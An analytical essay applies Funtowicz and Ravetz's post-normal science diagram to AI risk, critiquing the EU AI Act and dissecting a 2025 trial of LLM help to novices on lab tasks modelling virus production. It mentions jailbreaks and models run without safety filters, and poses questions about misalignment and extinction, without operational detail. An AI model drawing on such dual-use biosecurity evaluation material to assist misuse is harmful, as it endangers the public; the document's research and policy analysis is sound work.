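# Placing AI risk questions on Funtowicz and Ravetz's diagram of systems uncertainty and decision stakes

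## What the diagram says and where it came from

Post-normal science is a theory of how science can serve public decisions when the facts are uncertain or the parties disagree about what matters. Silvio Funtowicz, a philosopher of science, and Jerome Ravetz, who moved from mathematics to the history and philosophy of science, developed it during the 1980s and early 1990s. Its best-known part is a diagram. One axis represents how far a system is beyond what people can know or manage, and the other represents how much is at stake in the decision. A problem's position on the diagram shows which of three ways of working suits it: applied science, professional consultancy or post-normal science. The standard account is their 1993 article in the journal *Futures*, *Science for the Post-Normal Age*.

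Funtowicz and Ravetz drew their cases from nuclear power, pollution, medicine, dams and climate. Anyone placing a question about artificial intelligence on the diagram therefore has to work mainly from the definitions, and small differences in wording can move a question from one zone to another.

### From reactor safety to the diagram

The diagram grew out of criticism of probabilistic risk assessment, a method that estimates the chance of a serious accident by combining estimates for the separate failures that could lead to it. Ravetz (2006), in *Post-Normal Science and the complexity of transitions towards sustainability*, recalls that the field arose mainly to serve civil nuclear power, and that it applied standard mathematics to problems where the uncertainties were overwhelming. The policy argument built on it was that a risk of one in a million is acceptable, the calculation gives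 this installation such a risk, and science has therefore proved the installation safe. People who objected were branded as subversives or sectarians.

The inputs were the weak point. Funtowicz and Ravetz point out that in many studies of industrial risk, the best numbers available may be guesses collected from experts, and the only check on the output may be a comparison with other models that nobody can test either. A study could therefore produce an exact-looking figure even though little had been measured. In a chapter for *Science, Politics and Morality*, a collection edited by von Schomberg (1993), they also ask who has expertise in choosing experts.

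In 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania had an accident. The chapter in von Schomberg contrasts the confidence of the Rasmussen report, an American study of reactor safety from a few years earlier, with the open bewilderment of the experts during the weekend of the accident. The reactor had been running for only a few months, and Ravetz recalls that the odds of a serious accident there had been assessed at one in a million. He writes that it "exploded", though the core only partly melted. A single accident cannot strictly refute a small probability, but one so soon makes the estimate hard to believe. Ravetz says risk analysts then had to admit a category of "zero-infinity" risks, with negligible probability and unacceptable harm. Their method multiplies probability by harm, and zero times infinity has no definite value, so the method gives no answer for the risks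 that frighten people most.

Funtowicz and Ravetz (1985) made their first threefold division in *Three Types of Risk Assessment*, a chapter in a volume on risk analysis in the private sector. Its references include comparisons of liquefied gas terminals, expert opinion on rare earthquakes, and two official British investigations of industrial hazards around Canvey Island. By 1992 they were using the name "postnormal science", which appears in the title of *Risk Management as a Postnormal Science* (Funtowicz and Ravetz, 1992), a three-page piece in the journal *Risk Analysis*. A year later, in the *Futures* article, they extended the scheme from risk assessments to problem-solving in general.

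"Post-normal" plays on "normal science", the historian Thomas Kuhn's name for the routine puzzle-solving between scientific revolutions. The physicist Alvin Weinberg had already argued in 1972 that some questions look scientific but cannot be answered by science, and he called them "trans-science". He saw the difference as one of degree, since better technique or more money might turn a trans-scientific question into an ordinary one. Funtowicz and Ravetz wanted a difference in kind, and Ravetz describes how they argued for it by finding an intermediate case that nobody could deny. Surgeons and engineers use science, but their problems and methods differ from a researcher's. A critic who grants this accepts that research is not the only model for using science, which leaves room for a third practice beyond research and professional work. This argument doesn't prove that the third practice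 exists, so that part of the case has to rest on the account of uncertainty and stakes.

### The two axes

The horizontal axis is labelled "systems uncertainties", Funtowicz and Ravetz's term for problems of understanding or managing "an inherently complex reality", as opposed to discovering a particular fact. They distinguish three levels.

At the technical level, uncertainty is inexactness. A measurement has an error bar, and standard routines, mostly statistical, handle it. At the methodological level, the uncertainty is about reliability, or whether the theory or method suits the case. No routine settles this, so a skilled person has to judge. At the epistemological level, the core of the problem is an uncertainty that nobody can remove. Funtowicz and Ravetz call this the "border with ignorance" and give the example of computer modellers who recognise that whatever their model leaves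 out could ruin the whole exercise.

Funtowicz and Ravetz (1994), in *The worth of a songbird*, explain the levels of uncertainty using target-shooting. Shots that cluster closely show high precision, but for high accuracy they must also land near the bullseye. A further uncertainty is whether there is a target at all. More shots will give a better idea of the spread, and adjusting the sights may bring the cluster to the centre, but neither helps if there is no target.

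The same paper criticizes the economist William Nordhaus's 1991 estimate of how a doubling of carbon dioxide would affect the American economy. His table has eleven entries and ends in a loss of $6.23 billion, or 0.26% of national income. Five of the entries have no figure, only marks such as a question mark or the word "small". The entry for farms ranges from a loss of $10.6 billion to a gain of $9.7 billion. Including that range in the sum puts the total anywhere between a loss of about 0.7% and a gain of about 0.2%. (Funtowicz and Ravetz give 0.44% and 0.4%, which is the range for farms alone, but their criticism still holds because the total could be either a loss or a gain.) Nordhaus handled the technical level well and gave ranges for most of his estimates. At the methodological level he relied on what he called an informed hunch that the loss would stay below 2%. His list of things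 the analysis ignored shows where it borders on ignorance. The two decimal places in 0.26% don't reflect the uncertainty at either of those deeper levels.

The vertical axis, "decision stakes", covers the costs, benefits and value commitments of all the parties to an issue. Funtowicz and Ravetz label the low end "simple purposes". Here, someone has paid for research that has a straightforward use, and the researcher is not concerned with what happens to the result afterwards. Further up, the stakes are more complex because a professional serves a client whose purposes cannot be reduced to one perfectly defined goal. The top of the axis is "conflicting purposes", where the parties want different things from the decision.

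So far the vertical axis has concerned how well people's purposes agree. The chapter in von Schomberg instead describes it by the size of the stakes, which are minimal for applied science, moderate to severe for consultancy (as with a doctor responsible for one patient), and can include the survival of civilisation or of life on the planet for post-normal science. The two descriptions usually go together, but a very large harm that everybody wants to avoid is high in size and less obviously high in conflict. Aven (2013) compares the diagram with newer ways of describing risk and finds that its axes resemble a pairing of consequences and their severity with the uncertainty about them. The resemblance is closest when the vertical axis is read as size.

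The axes are not fully independent, because a dispute about values can move a problem outward along both. In the last of the four figures in the *Futures* article, the far end of the horizontal axis is labelled "epistemological/ethical". Uncertainty there includes not knowing what would be right. Funtowicz and Ravetz give the example of choosing between people who would gain from a development and a species it would harm.

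### Three zones and a corner

Ravetz (2016), in *Democratizing Science in an Age of Uncertainty*, calls the figure a "quadrant rainbow", a quarter circle centred on the bottom-left corner, where the two axes meet. Arcs divide it into bands for applied science, professional consultancy and post-normal science, from innermost to outermost. Core science, research for its own sake, clusters at the corner. Funtowicz and Ravetz give each practice a goal, and with each step outward more people have a say in judging the quality of the work.

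| Practice | Goal | Uncertainty | Who judges quality, and by what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core science | Curiosity-motivated | Low: the puzzle looks soluble | Specialist peers, mainly by the research process |
| Applied science | Mission-oriented | Technical | Users too, by the product |
| Professional consultancy | Client-serving | Methodological | Clients too; much depends on the person who does the work |
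| Post-normal science | Issue-driven | Epistemological or ethical | Everyone with a stake, by process, product, person and, in the last resort, purpose |

A problem belongs to applied science only when both uncertainty and stakes are low. The defining feature of this work is that any competent practitioner should be able to reproduce an experiment, because it deals with an isolated and controlled system. The result then predicts how similar systems will behave under similar conditions, but it may not hold under different ones. For example, an average reading for a toxic substance may serve a regulator's general purposes but miss a dangerous peak or the harm to a susceptible group. This is one reason why users as well as scientists have to judge the results.

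Professional consultancy deals with single cases. Nobody expects two architects to draw the same building from one brief, and a patient can ask for a second opinion without insulting the first doctor. Funtowicz and Ravetz argue that it would be just as unrealistic to expect two safety engineers analysing the hazards of a complex installation to arrive at the same model, or even the same conclusions. Such disagreement is healthy in consultancy, though the public takes it to mean that one of the experts must be incompetent. A fairly practical way to tell the inner zone from the middle one is therefore to ask whether two competent people, working separately, would have to get the same answer.

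Consultants also differ from scientists in their responsibility. A scientist has finished when the problem is solved, but a consultant is responsible for what happens to the client and has to weigh the harm each kind of mistake would do. Ravetz's example is a surgeon, who relies on a great deal of science and equipment but knows that an operation may still surprise her once she has begun. A mistake may kill one person, but not thousands. Ravetz therefore rates both the uncertainty and the stakes as intermediate. Most engineering is routine craft that uses the results of applied science, but at its highest levels it becomes consultancy.

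In the chapter in von Schomberg, the paradigm case for the outer zone is the design of a store for long-lived nuclear waste that must stay secure for ten thousand years. Funtowicz and Ravetz also work through the preparations for a rise in sea level. The chain of causes runs from human emissions through the biosphere and the climate to the sea, and every link is uncertain. Harbour cities would have to start rebuilding long before the facts were known. If the authorities asked for sacrifices by appealing to scientific certainty, Funtowicz and Ravetz expect that they would fail, because the science is the soft part of the argument and people's value commitments are the hard part.

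Funtowicz and Ravetz do not count all curiosity-driven research as "normal", so the motive behind a piece of research doesn't determine where it lies on the diagram. Core science is near the corner because scientists seldom take up a problem unless they expect to solve it, and because no outside interest depends on the result. Revolutionary research meets neither condition. Galileo's astronomy raised issues from observing technique to religious orthodoxy, so both its uncertainties and its stakes were extreme, though it had no industrial use. Funtowicz and Ravetz say that Darwin's *The Origin of Species* could be described the same way.

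### One high axis, or four conditions together

The *Futures* article contains two different tests for whether a problem is post-normal. In the abstract, Funtowicz and Ravetz call post-normal science appropriate when "either attribute is high", meaning uncertainty or stakes. Their better-known phrase describes issues where "facts are uncertain, values in dispute, stakes high and decisions urgent". This second test is much stricter because it requires all four conditions, and it includes urgency, which is not on the diagram.

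Most of the evidence favours the looser reading, that either high uncertainty or high stakes is enough. Funtowicz and Ravetz again write "or" when they introduce the outer zone. Their chapter in von Schomberg puts "typically" before the four conditions, so the conditions describe the usual case. In 2006 Ravetz discussed episodes in medicine and public health where the uncertainties were low by the time anyone listened to the critics, but prestige, power or profit was at risk. He called such issues "definitely post-normal". In 2016 he wrote "either or both", as Funtowicz does in a later short guide. But the guide also mistakenly assigns to normal science any problem where uncertainty "or" stakes are small, which would put a problem with small uncertainty and enormous stakes in both the inner and outer zones. The 1993 rule avoids this because it requires both to be low for applied science.

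The drawing also fits the looser reading. Each band curves to meet both axes, so a problem far out along one axis lands in the outermost band however low it is on the other. One shouldn't infer more than this from the geometry. Suppose each axis ran from 0 to 3, with arcs at 1 and 2. A problem at 1.5 on both would lie about 2.1 from the corner, in the outer band, though it is only halfway along each axis. Funtowicz and Ravetz say they are not trying to put numbers on the axes, and where the text and the drawing disagree, the text is the safer guide.

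The two readings differ on problems that are high on only one axis, and the chapter in von Schomberg has examples for each axis. Its high-stakes examples are the gas leak at Bhopal, the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* and the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill. Inquiries into many such disasters found that the physical causes and the bad management had been well known beforehand, yet better regulation, redress for the victims and punishment for the culpable can take years or decades. If one high axis is enough, these are post-normal problems, and Funtowicz and Ravetz argue that more science won't settle them because a party whose interests are threatened can always find some methodological point on which to challenge a result. On the stricter reading, they aren't post-normal because the facts were never uncertain enough, so the engineers' findings stand and the remaining questions are for courts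 and parliaments.

Cosmology is the example of high uncertainty without high stakes. Data are sparse, theories are hard to test, and experts share the discussion with amateurs, popularisers, philosophers and theologians. Cosmology is post-normal on the looser reading, but on the stricter one it remains speculative science with a large audience.

Cosmology is the less convincing of the two examples. Funtowicz and Ravetz's argument for bringing outsiders into the judgement of science rests on decisions that people must live with, and no such decision depends on the age of the universe. The disasters fit that argument much better. The looser rule also has a drawback, since almost any public question in which someone powerful stands to lose could qualify, whereas Ravetz himself thinks most uses of science in human affairs are fairly straightforward. The rule stays usable if "high" keeps the meaning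 it has on the axes, irremovable uncertainty or purposes in real conflict, and isn't loosened to mean "considerable". It also helps to state which axis moved a problem outward on the diagram, because the two call for different remedies. Research may in time reduce uncertainty, but it does little to settle a dispute over who should bear the burden.

### Routine science inside a post-normal problem

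Ordinary science still has a place in problems in the outer zone. Funtowicz and Ravetz build up the diagram over several figures, showing applied science first alone, then inside professional consultancy, and finally both inside post-normal science. They say the labels still refer to the same routine practices when a wider zone encloses them. The chemist calibrates the same instruments and runs the same statistics, but broader communities now set the problem and evaluate the solution by their own criteria.

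The chapter in von Schomberg shows this with a dam. Building one calls on accepted physics and on studies of the local ground and water, which are applied science. These don't determine the shape of the dam, so a professional has to balance storing water, generating power, controlling floods, irrigating fields and providing for leisure, with uncertain data and competing interests. The lake will also cover people's homes, farms and religious monuments, and the project may do lasting damage to the district's water cycle or perhaps even cause local earthquakes. These issues make the project as a whole post-normal. The survey of the bedrock is still applied science, but the surveyor can no longer assume that it answers the question people are asking. Parts of one project can thus sit in different zones, and the project itself may move between zones as research and debate go on.

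Funtowicz and Ravetz call the broader group that does the judging the extended peer community. It consists of everyone with a stake in an issue, and its members help assess the science used on that issue. Funtowicz and Ravetz present this as quality control, the work that referees do for a journal. People who live with a problem know its symptoms and care whether the official reassurances are sound. They also bring "extended facts", such as anecdotes, informal surveys and leaked documents. In one of the authors' examples, local citizens were the first to notice the pattern of Lyme disease in what had seemed to be vague symptoms. Funtowicz and Ravetz do not dispute the technical competence of scientists in their accepted fields. They also concede that some participants will treat scientists as hired guns or ignore any evidence that weakens their case.

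Ravetz admits that he was troubled for a long time by the question of what a layperson can add to a technical argument. He trained in pure mathematics, where fewer than a dozen people might be able to check a given proof and an untrained reader has nothing to offer. He changed his mind over a case in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where a group of citizens assessed the hazards of a laboratory that Harvard planned for recombinant DNA experiments. The building had ants, and no one could get rid of them without shutting down and cleaning out all the labs. People didn't need to be entomologists to see that ants wandering out of such a laboratory were a biohazard. He concluded that when science enters policy, the doubt is usually about how the work relates to a real situation and seldom about the deep theory. His argument for extending the peer community is therefore weaker where the doubt is about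 the theory.

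## How to state an AI question narrowly enough to place it

### Two placements of AI as a whole

Two authors have placed AI as a whole in the outer zone, and both use the stricter test, which requires all four conditions to hold. Kuziemski's *A Precautionary Approach to Artificial Intelligence* (Project Syndicate, 2018) calls AI "a perfect example" of a post-normal puzzle and argues that policymakers can't wait for science to catch up. Kuziemski sorts AI scholars into two groups and is not persuaded by the research of either. The "singularitarians" regard AI as a threat to humanity's existence but generally expect its benefits to outweigh its harms, and the "presentists" study matters such as fairness, transparency and the effect of automation on jobs.

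His example is *MIT Technology Review*'s comparison of 19 major studies of job losses. Forecasts of the number of jobs destroyed worldwide ranged from 1.8 million to two billion, a more than thousandfold difference. Some of that difference probably reflects deep uncertainty, but forecasters who choose different years, or count different changes as the loss of a job, would get different totals even if they agreed about the technology.

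*A Post-Normal Science Framework for Rethinking EU AI Governance* (Amodio, 2025) makes a longer argument about the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. Amodio is a professor of comparative law.

Amodio begins with the four conditions. The facts are uncertain because researchers only partly understand how AI systems learn and generalise, and governments must write rules before they know what the systems can do. Values are in dispute because there is no agreed way to weigh privacy or dignity against economic gain, and governments themselves disagree. At the Paris summit of February 2025, the United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign the declaration on open, inclusive and safe AI. The stakes include discrimination, surveillance and the loss of work. On urgency, she recalls that social media reshaped societies before anyone had set up adequate safeguards.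 She also calls AI a "zero-infinity" problem, meaning that its harms look negligible today but may become vast, which is a looser use of the term than Ravetz's.

Amodio then separates three states of knowledge. With a risk in the narrow sense, an analyst can attach a probability and a size to the harm. With a "known unknown", people recognise a possible effect but can't quantify it. With an "unknown unknown", nobody has thought of the harm. She argues that the Act's main tools suit only risks in the narrow sense.

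One of those tools sorts AI systems into four levels of risk: unacceptable, high, limited and minimal. The Act bans systems at the top level, and Amodio considers this ban its only explicitly precautionary measure. Article 9 requires risk management only for systems that the Act designates as high-risk. A system that becomes dangerous because someone misuses it in a sensitive setting can therefore fall outside this requirement.

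Another tool is the conformity assessment, a check that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. Providers must also monitor the system after it goes on sale, but Amodio objects that this monitoring concentrates on "known and reasonably foreseeable risks". It could miss a gradual spread to more intrusive uses, or new "jailbreaks", ways of getting a model past its safeguards. She argues that the lawmakers were inconsistent because they recognised that AI systems change unpredictably but relied on certificates designed for finished products.

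The last part of her argument concerns standards. Engineers can't tell what to do from words such as "fairness" and "robustness" in a law, so two private bodies, CEN and CENELEC, lead the work of turning them into technical requirements. Once the EU's Official Journal cites such a standard, a company that follows it gains a "presumption of conformity", which means the authorities treat compliance with the standard as compliance with the Act. The people who write the standard therefore decide much of what the law means in practice. Consumer groups and trade unions may take part, and the committee on AI has a task group on inclusiveness, but companies have far more staff and money for the work. Amodio fears that industry's priorities will end up in the standards as if they were neutral technical facts.

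Amodio proposes bringing extended peer communities into the process and points to two UNESCO methods as models. In the Readiness Assessment Methodology, committees from government, business, universities and civil society assess how prepared a country is for AI. The Ethical Impact Assessment involves consulting the people a system may affect. She also credits UNESCO with asking whether a technology should be deployed at all.

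The point about standards is the strongest part of this case. It concerns who makes particular choices, so it would hold even if much of AI were well understood. Her claim that AI lacks the knowability the Act depends on is harder to accept as a claim about every system the Act covers. For example, an auditor can count how often a piece of software rejects job applicants, but can't tell from that count what the software will do after its next update.

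### Why "AI" is too broad

The word "AI" covers both a model's score on a set of puzzles and the survival of humanity. Funtowicz and Ravetz suggest that an analyst can characterise an issue by its leading elements. If human extinction is one of them, it will dominate, and "AI" will fall in the outer zone before anyone has looked at a particular system. "Chemistry" would fall there too, since it covers nerve gas as well as the boiling point of water. Placing "AI" there may be correct, but it is of little use to someone deciding whether to trust a test score.

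"Existential risk from AI" is still too broad to place on the diagram. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) searched two large databases of academic journals and narrowed 233 results to 81 peer-reviewed papers on the subject. The papers use "AI" for very different things. Many define it by comparison with human performance, as in the Turing test or in contests at complex games. Others define it by consciousness, autonomy or moral feeling, and one assumes that AI will develop motives once it becomes aware of its own mortality. There is no test for awareness comparable to checking who won a game. Two authors who write about "the risk from AI" may therefore be writing about different things.

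Bareis and colleagues conclude that nobody can prove or disprove these futures, only judge how plausible they are. This seems right for a whole scenario running from a research breakthrough to the end of humanity, but it doesn't follow that it's right for each claim within the scenario. Funtowicz and Ravetz expect different aspects of one problem to lie in different zones of their diagram.

### Five things to name

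A question is narrow enough to place once someone has named the claim, the system, the period, the decision the answer will inform, and who makes that decision. The first three mostly determine how uncertain the question is, and the last two mostly determine what is at stake. This procedure is an inference from Funtowicz and Ravetz's definitions, and they do not set it out.

Amodio mentions a hiring algorithm that disproportionately screens out candidates from certain racial or gender groups. The question "Is AI fair in hiring?" is too broad to place on the diagram, but it can be narrowed.

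**The claim** should be a sentence that could turn out to be false, such as "this software rejects women more often than men with the same qualifications". It matters whether the claim is that a system *can* do something or that it *never will*. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) treats this as a basic difference between research on capability and research on safety. One success shows that a model can solve a problem, but no number of harmless answers shows that it will never give a harmful one, because the possible inputs are practically unlimited and a tester can try only some of them. A score of 99.9% may be excellent for a capability, but safety research still has to explain the remaining 0.1%.

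**The system** means a particular version in a particular setting. Some hiring software keeps adjusting its rules as new data come in, so an audit in March may not describe the software in June. For a language model, the setting includes the harness, the software that determines the model's tools, memory and number of attempts during a test. Outsiders often lack these details. In a pilot study, Navaie coded ten papers on alignment, the work of making AI systems act as people intend. Only one met the marker for transparency, and none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. Ten papers coded by one person are thin evidence, but even the upper end of the statistical range for independent checking is under 28% of such papers.

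**The period** a question covers can change what kind of answer it needs. An employer who asks about last year's rejection rate wants a count. If the employer asks about the next twenty years, the answer depends on software that nobody has written and on jobs that may not exist. Kuziemski's range of job forecasts would be easier to interpret if every forecast had been for the same year.

The decision belongs in the question because the stakes depend on what people will do with the answer. Little depends on the rejection rate if a researcher uses it to compare two statistical methods. But a company might use the same figure to decide whether to keep the software, or a court might use it to decide whether to award damages to thousands of people.

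Funtowicz and Ravetz describe how a scientifically simple question can leave applied science. The company that paid for a project may own the results. If those results bear on public policy, a dispute over confidentiality can start, and journalists, lawyers and pressure groups may join in. A company that refused to publish its rejection rates could start a fight over the public's right to know, even though the rates would still be easy to calculate.

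**Who decides** can affect how uncertain a question appears. Funtowicz and Ravetz contrast the consultant, who serves a client, with the "expert", who is employed to advise and is responsible to the employer. Because the expert's stakes are simpler, the uncertainties look smaller to the expert. An engineer at the company that sells the hiring software and an adviser to rejected applicants could therefore honestly place the same question differently. Naming the decider also shows who has no part in the decision, in this case the applicants, who bear the consequences of the employer's choice of software.

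### What splitting can hide

Narrowing a question in this way risks hiding a value judgement in a part that looks technical. In *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making*, Orwat, Bareis and colleagues (2022) examined the AI Act when it was still a proposal and found such judgements throughout the assessment of risk. Someone has to choose a conception of fairness, a metric for it, a way of adding up different harms, and an acceptable level of risk. Most providers of high-risk systems would have assessed themselves under the proposal, so the companies selling the systems would have made many of these choices.

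If women had less access to the training that employers value, the phrase "with the same qualifications" in the hiring claim removes that disadvantage from the comparison, even though it sounds like ordinary statistical care. An auditor could do every calculation correctly and report no difference, and people who object to the unequal access would still consider the result unfair.

In a later chapter, Funtowicz and Ravetz (2008) warn against analysing safety as a set of separate parts. They call safety an exemplar of the post-normal approach because a "linear, reductionist analysis" can't manage it. They favour asking "what about?" and "what if?", which someone who looks only at separate parts may never ask. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2019) describes an emerging consensus, among both researchers who study fairness in present systems and those who study existential risk, that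 technical methods can't fully capture values such as safety or fairness.

Under the nesting rule, the wider community sets the task for the routine work and judges the answer. An auditor's calculation about a hiring system still has to be correct, and any competent statistician can check it. But applicants, unions and employers can dispute the choice of comparison, and if they reject it, a correct calculation doesn't settle whether the system is fair. Placing the calculation in applied science therefore doesn't place the question of fairness there.

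This answers the objection in principle, but it works only if outsiders know what choices the auditor made and have the means to challenge them. Amodio's account of the standards committees gives good reason to doubt that they usually do. Whoever narrows a question should write down what the narrowing left out and keep the broad question next to the narrow one.

Splitting a question can also make its value judgements explicit. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp object to defining existential risk as a loss of value, because the definition ties the field to one group's idea of what is valuable. They want researchers to study the risk of extinction separately from the ethics of extinction. But they also criticise simplistic models that treat risks as a set of threats. A reader who accepts both points would separate "could this happen?" from "how bad would it be?" and still ask how one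 danger might make another worse.

### The nine questions

The nine questions below cover capability, alignment and extinction. A frontier model is one of the most capable at a given time. Misalignment means an AI system pursues aims or behaves in ways its developers or users did not intend. The decisions and deciders in the table are examples, and changing either could change where a question falls on the diagram.

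| Question | A decision it could inform | Who might decide |
|---|---|---|
| **Capability** | | |
| 1. What does a model score on a fixed task set with a stated harness? | Which model to use for similar tasks | A buyer or developer |
| 2. How long a task can a frontier model complete? | How much work to hand over at once | An employer or developer |
| 3. When will AI do AI research without people? | When new safeguards must be ready | Developers and governments |
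| **Alignment** | | |
| 4. Does a training fix reduce a specified behaviour on a specified test? | Whether to keep the fix | The developer's research team |
| 5. Is a model's misalignment risk low enough for release? | Whether to release it | The developer, perhaps with a regulator |
| 6. Will present methods keep systems more capable than their overseers acting as intended, and as intended by whom? | Whether to build such systems with these methods | Developers and governments, though others may claim a say |
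| **Extinction** | | |
| 7. Could a named physical route, such as nuclear war, kill everyone? | Which protections to fund | Governments and research funders |
| 8. How probable is extinction through AI by 2100? | How much effort to put into preventing it | Governments, developers and funders |
| 9. Should frontier development slow down because of that risk? | The question is itself the decision | Governments and developers, though the result affects everyone |

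Some of these questions are still broad. Question 2 needs a stated success rate and a way of measuring length, usually the time a skilled person would take. Question 6 covers a whole class of systems, and its final clause leaves open whose intentions count. Narrowing it to one system, one behaviour and one test would make it far easier to answer, but would turn it into question 4.

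## How to judge how uncertain a question is

### Three tests

A narrow question can still be uncertain in several ways. Funtowicz and Ravetz divide the horizontal axis into technical, methodological and epistemological levels and describe who can manage each, but don't give a procedure for assigning a question to a level. The tests below are an attempt at one based on their definitions.

Uncertainty is technical if more data of the same kind, or a standard statistical method, would settle the question. If 50 applicants are too few to show whether hiring software treats women differently, 5,000 may be enough, and a statistician can work out how many the study needs.

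Uncertainty is methodological when competent people get different answers because they choose different methods. More data won't end the disagreement, since it will only make each method's answer more exact. Before classifying a question this way, an assessor should rule out that somebody made a mistake or that the studies answered different questions.

Uncertainty is epistemological when nobody knows whether the model of the problem includes what matters. A "model" here is any account of what causes what, whether or not it runs on a computer. Nobody can list everything a model leaves out, so an assessor has to look for signs of this uncertainty. One sign is that nobody can describe a feasible study that would settle the question. Another is that the answer depends heavily on poorly supported assumptions.

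*What do I make of your Latinorum?* (Saltelli, Guimarães Pereira and colleagues, 2012) gives an example of such assumptions. In 2000 the Health Council of the Netherlands reported a fairly consistent association between childhood leukaemia and living near overhead power lines. A ministry asked the national public health institute how many cases the lines would account for if the association were causal, and the institute calculated 0.4 to 0.5 extra cases a year, out of about 110. Reviewers later found 35 assumptions behind this figure. The most influential ones tended to have the weakest support, and the assumption that power lines cause leukaemia at all was at the top of the list. The most troublesome assumptions came with numbers borrowed from other disciplines, so someone who checked only the institute's own arithmetic would have missed them.

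A vaguely worded question can look deeply uncertain. *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessment*, a document on the European Food Safety Authority's methods, treats the uncertainty of an ill-defined question as literally unquantifiable. Rewording the question may fix this, so checking the wording should come before the epistemological test.

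Every study leaves something out, so an assessor could also make the mistake of finding epistemological uncertainty in every question. A workable rule is to consider only doubts that could change the decision and assign the question to the deepest level of uncertainty among them.

### A trial of AI help in the laboratory

One experiment raises doubts at all three levels. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether large language models (LLMs) help beginners do laboratory work that could be misused. They recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants attempted five tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. None of the tasks involved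 a dangerous virus.

The AI group could use the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group each participant was in.

The main outcome, fixed in advance, was completion of three core tasks. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed all three. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. A ratio of 1 would mean that AI made no difference.

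Hong and colleagues then made an estimate they had not planned before the trial. They pooled the evidence from all five tasks using a Bayesian model, which combines the data with starting assumptions about plausible values. For a hypothetical "typical" task of this kind, the estimated success rate with AI was about 1.4 times the rate without it, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. For the core sequence itself, the estimate was 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

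The first result leans towards AI hindering, and the later ones lean towards it helping. They don't contradict each other, since every interval includes 1, but they leave a reader unsure what the trial found, for different kinds of reasons.

### Doubts that a larger trial would reduce

The main result rests on nine successes, and two more in the AI group would have put that group ahead. With so few successes, sampling error makes the interval around 0.79 so wide that AI might have cut the completion rate by three quarters or more than doubled it.

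The researchers planned the trial expecting 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. Far fewer did, and they calculate that this left the trial with only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success. The finding of "no significant difference" is therefore weak evidence that AI made no difference.

All of this is technical uncertainty. A trial would need roughly 440 people in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds from the internet group's rate, according to the standard formula for comparing two proportions. Such a trial would be expensive, but seeing what it would achieve takes no special judgement.

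### Doubts about the endpoint and the participants

The result also depends on the endpoint, the outcome that the researchers count as success. In cell culture, one of the three core tasks, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded against 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance (P = 0.059). Among people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a statistically significant difference (P = 0.025). Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate than the internet group on 21 of them.

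There are reasons to use each of these measures. Completing the core sequence is closest to what an attacker would need, but when very few people finish, counting steps can reveal help that an all-or-nothing outcome misses. Including everyone preserves the randomized comparison, while looking only at regular attenders may tell us more about people who persist. A larger trial would make all these figures more precise, but it wouldn't show which to rely on.

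Even setting the pass mark required judgement. After the trial ended, the researchers lowered the mark for one core task to a fifth of the original because the limited materials they had supplied made the original unrealistic. They changed it before learning who had used AI, which guards against picking a mark to suit a result, but another competent team might have kept the original mark.

Other doubts concern the participants. Most were undergraduates, they had four hours of training in using language models, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the evidence, suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Hong and colleagues found no sign that prior experience changed the effect of AI on cell culture,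 though a trial of this size could easily miss such a difference.

Different kinds of study also suggest different answers. Luca Righetti, a co-author of the trial, writes in a post for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that OpenAI's o3 model had already outscored 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that AI raised the accuracy of novices working entirely on computers from about 5% to over 17%. It describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87, but that figure is a ratio of odds, and accuracy itself rose a little more than threefold.

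A test of the model alone suggests expert ability, a test of novices at a computer suggests a large benefit, and a test of novices in a laboratory suggests a small benefit or none. Stating the setting for each claim resolves part of the disagreement, but people still have to judge which method best shows what AI does for a novice. Participants in both groups of the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which somewhat supports the view that written questions don't cover everything laboratory work requires.

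A reanalysis of the same trial shows how much a conclusion can depend on one choice of method. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) looked at a core task in which participants had to choose materials before doing the practical work. The original coding had 56 people in the AI group requesting the right materials and only 12 completing the task, which made practical skill look like the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had requested several materials, some right and some wrong. Based on what people used in their last attempt, only 29 could have succeeded.

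Twelve successes out of 29 is 41%, compared with 21% on the old count. The number of successes is the same, but the explanation has changed, because bad advice from the models now looks like a substantial part of the problem. This matters for any forecast because a better model can correct bad advice more easily than it can supply hands-on skill. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes. Recruiting thousands more people and coding them the original way would have left the misleading explanation in place.

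### From a laboratory task to real danger

Governments are interested in such trials mainly because someone might use AI to cause an outbreak, but this trial tested only part of what that would require. Participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately instead of carrying one project through. Hong and colleagues warn that their result may not be a suitable estimate of worst-case risk. Righetti adds that the trial directly addresses only novices, so it doesn't show whether AI could help a team of experts design something new. He says nobody yet knows whether trials like this overestimate or underestimate AI's real-world effect.

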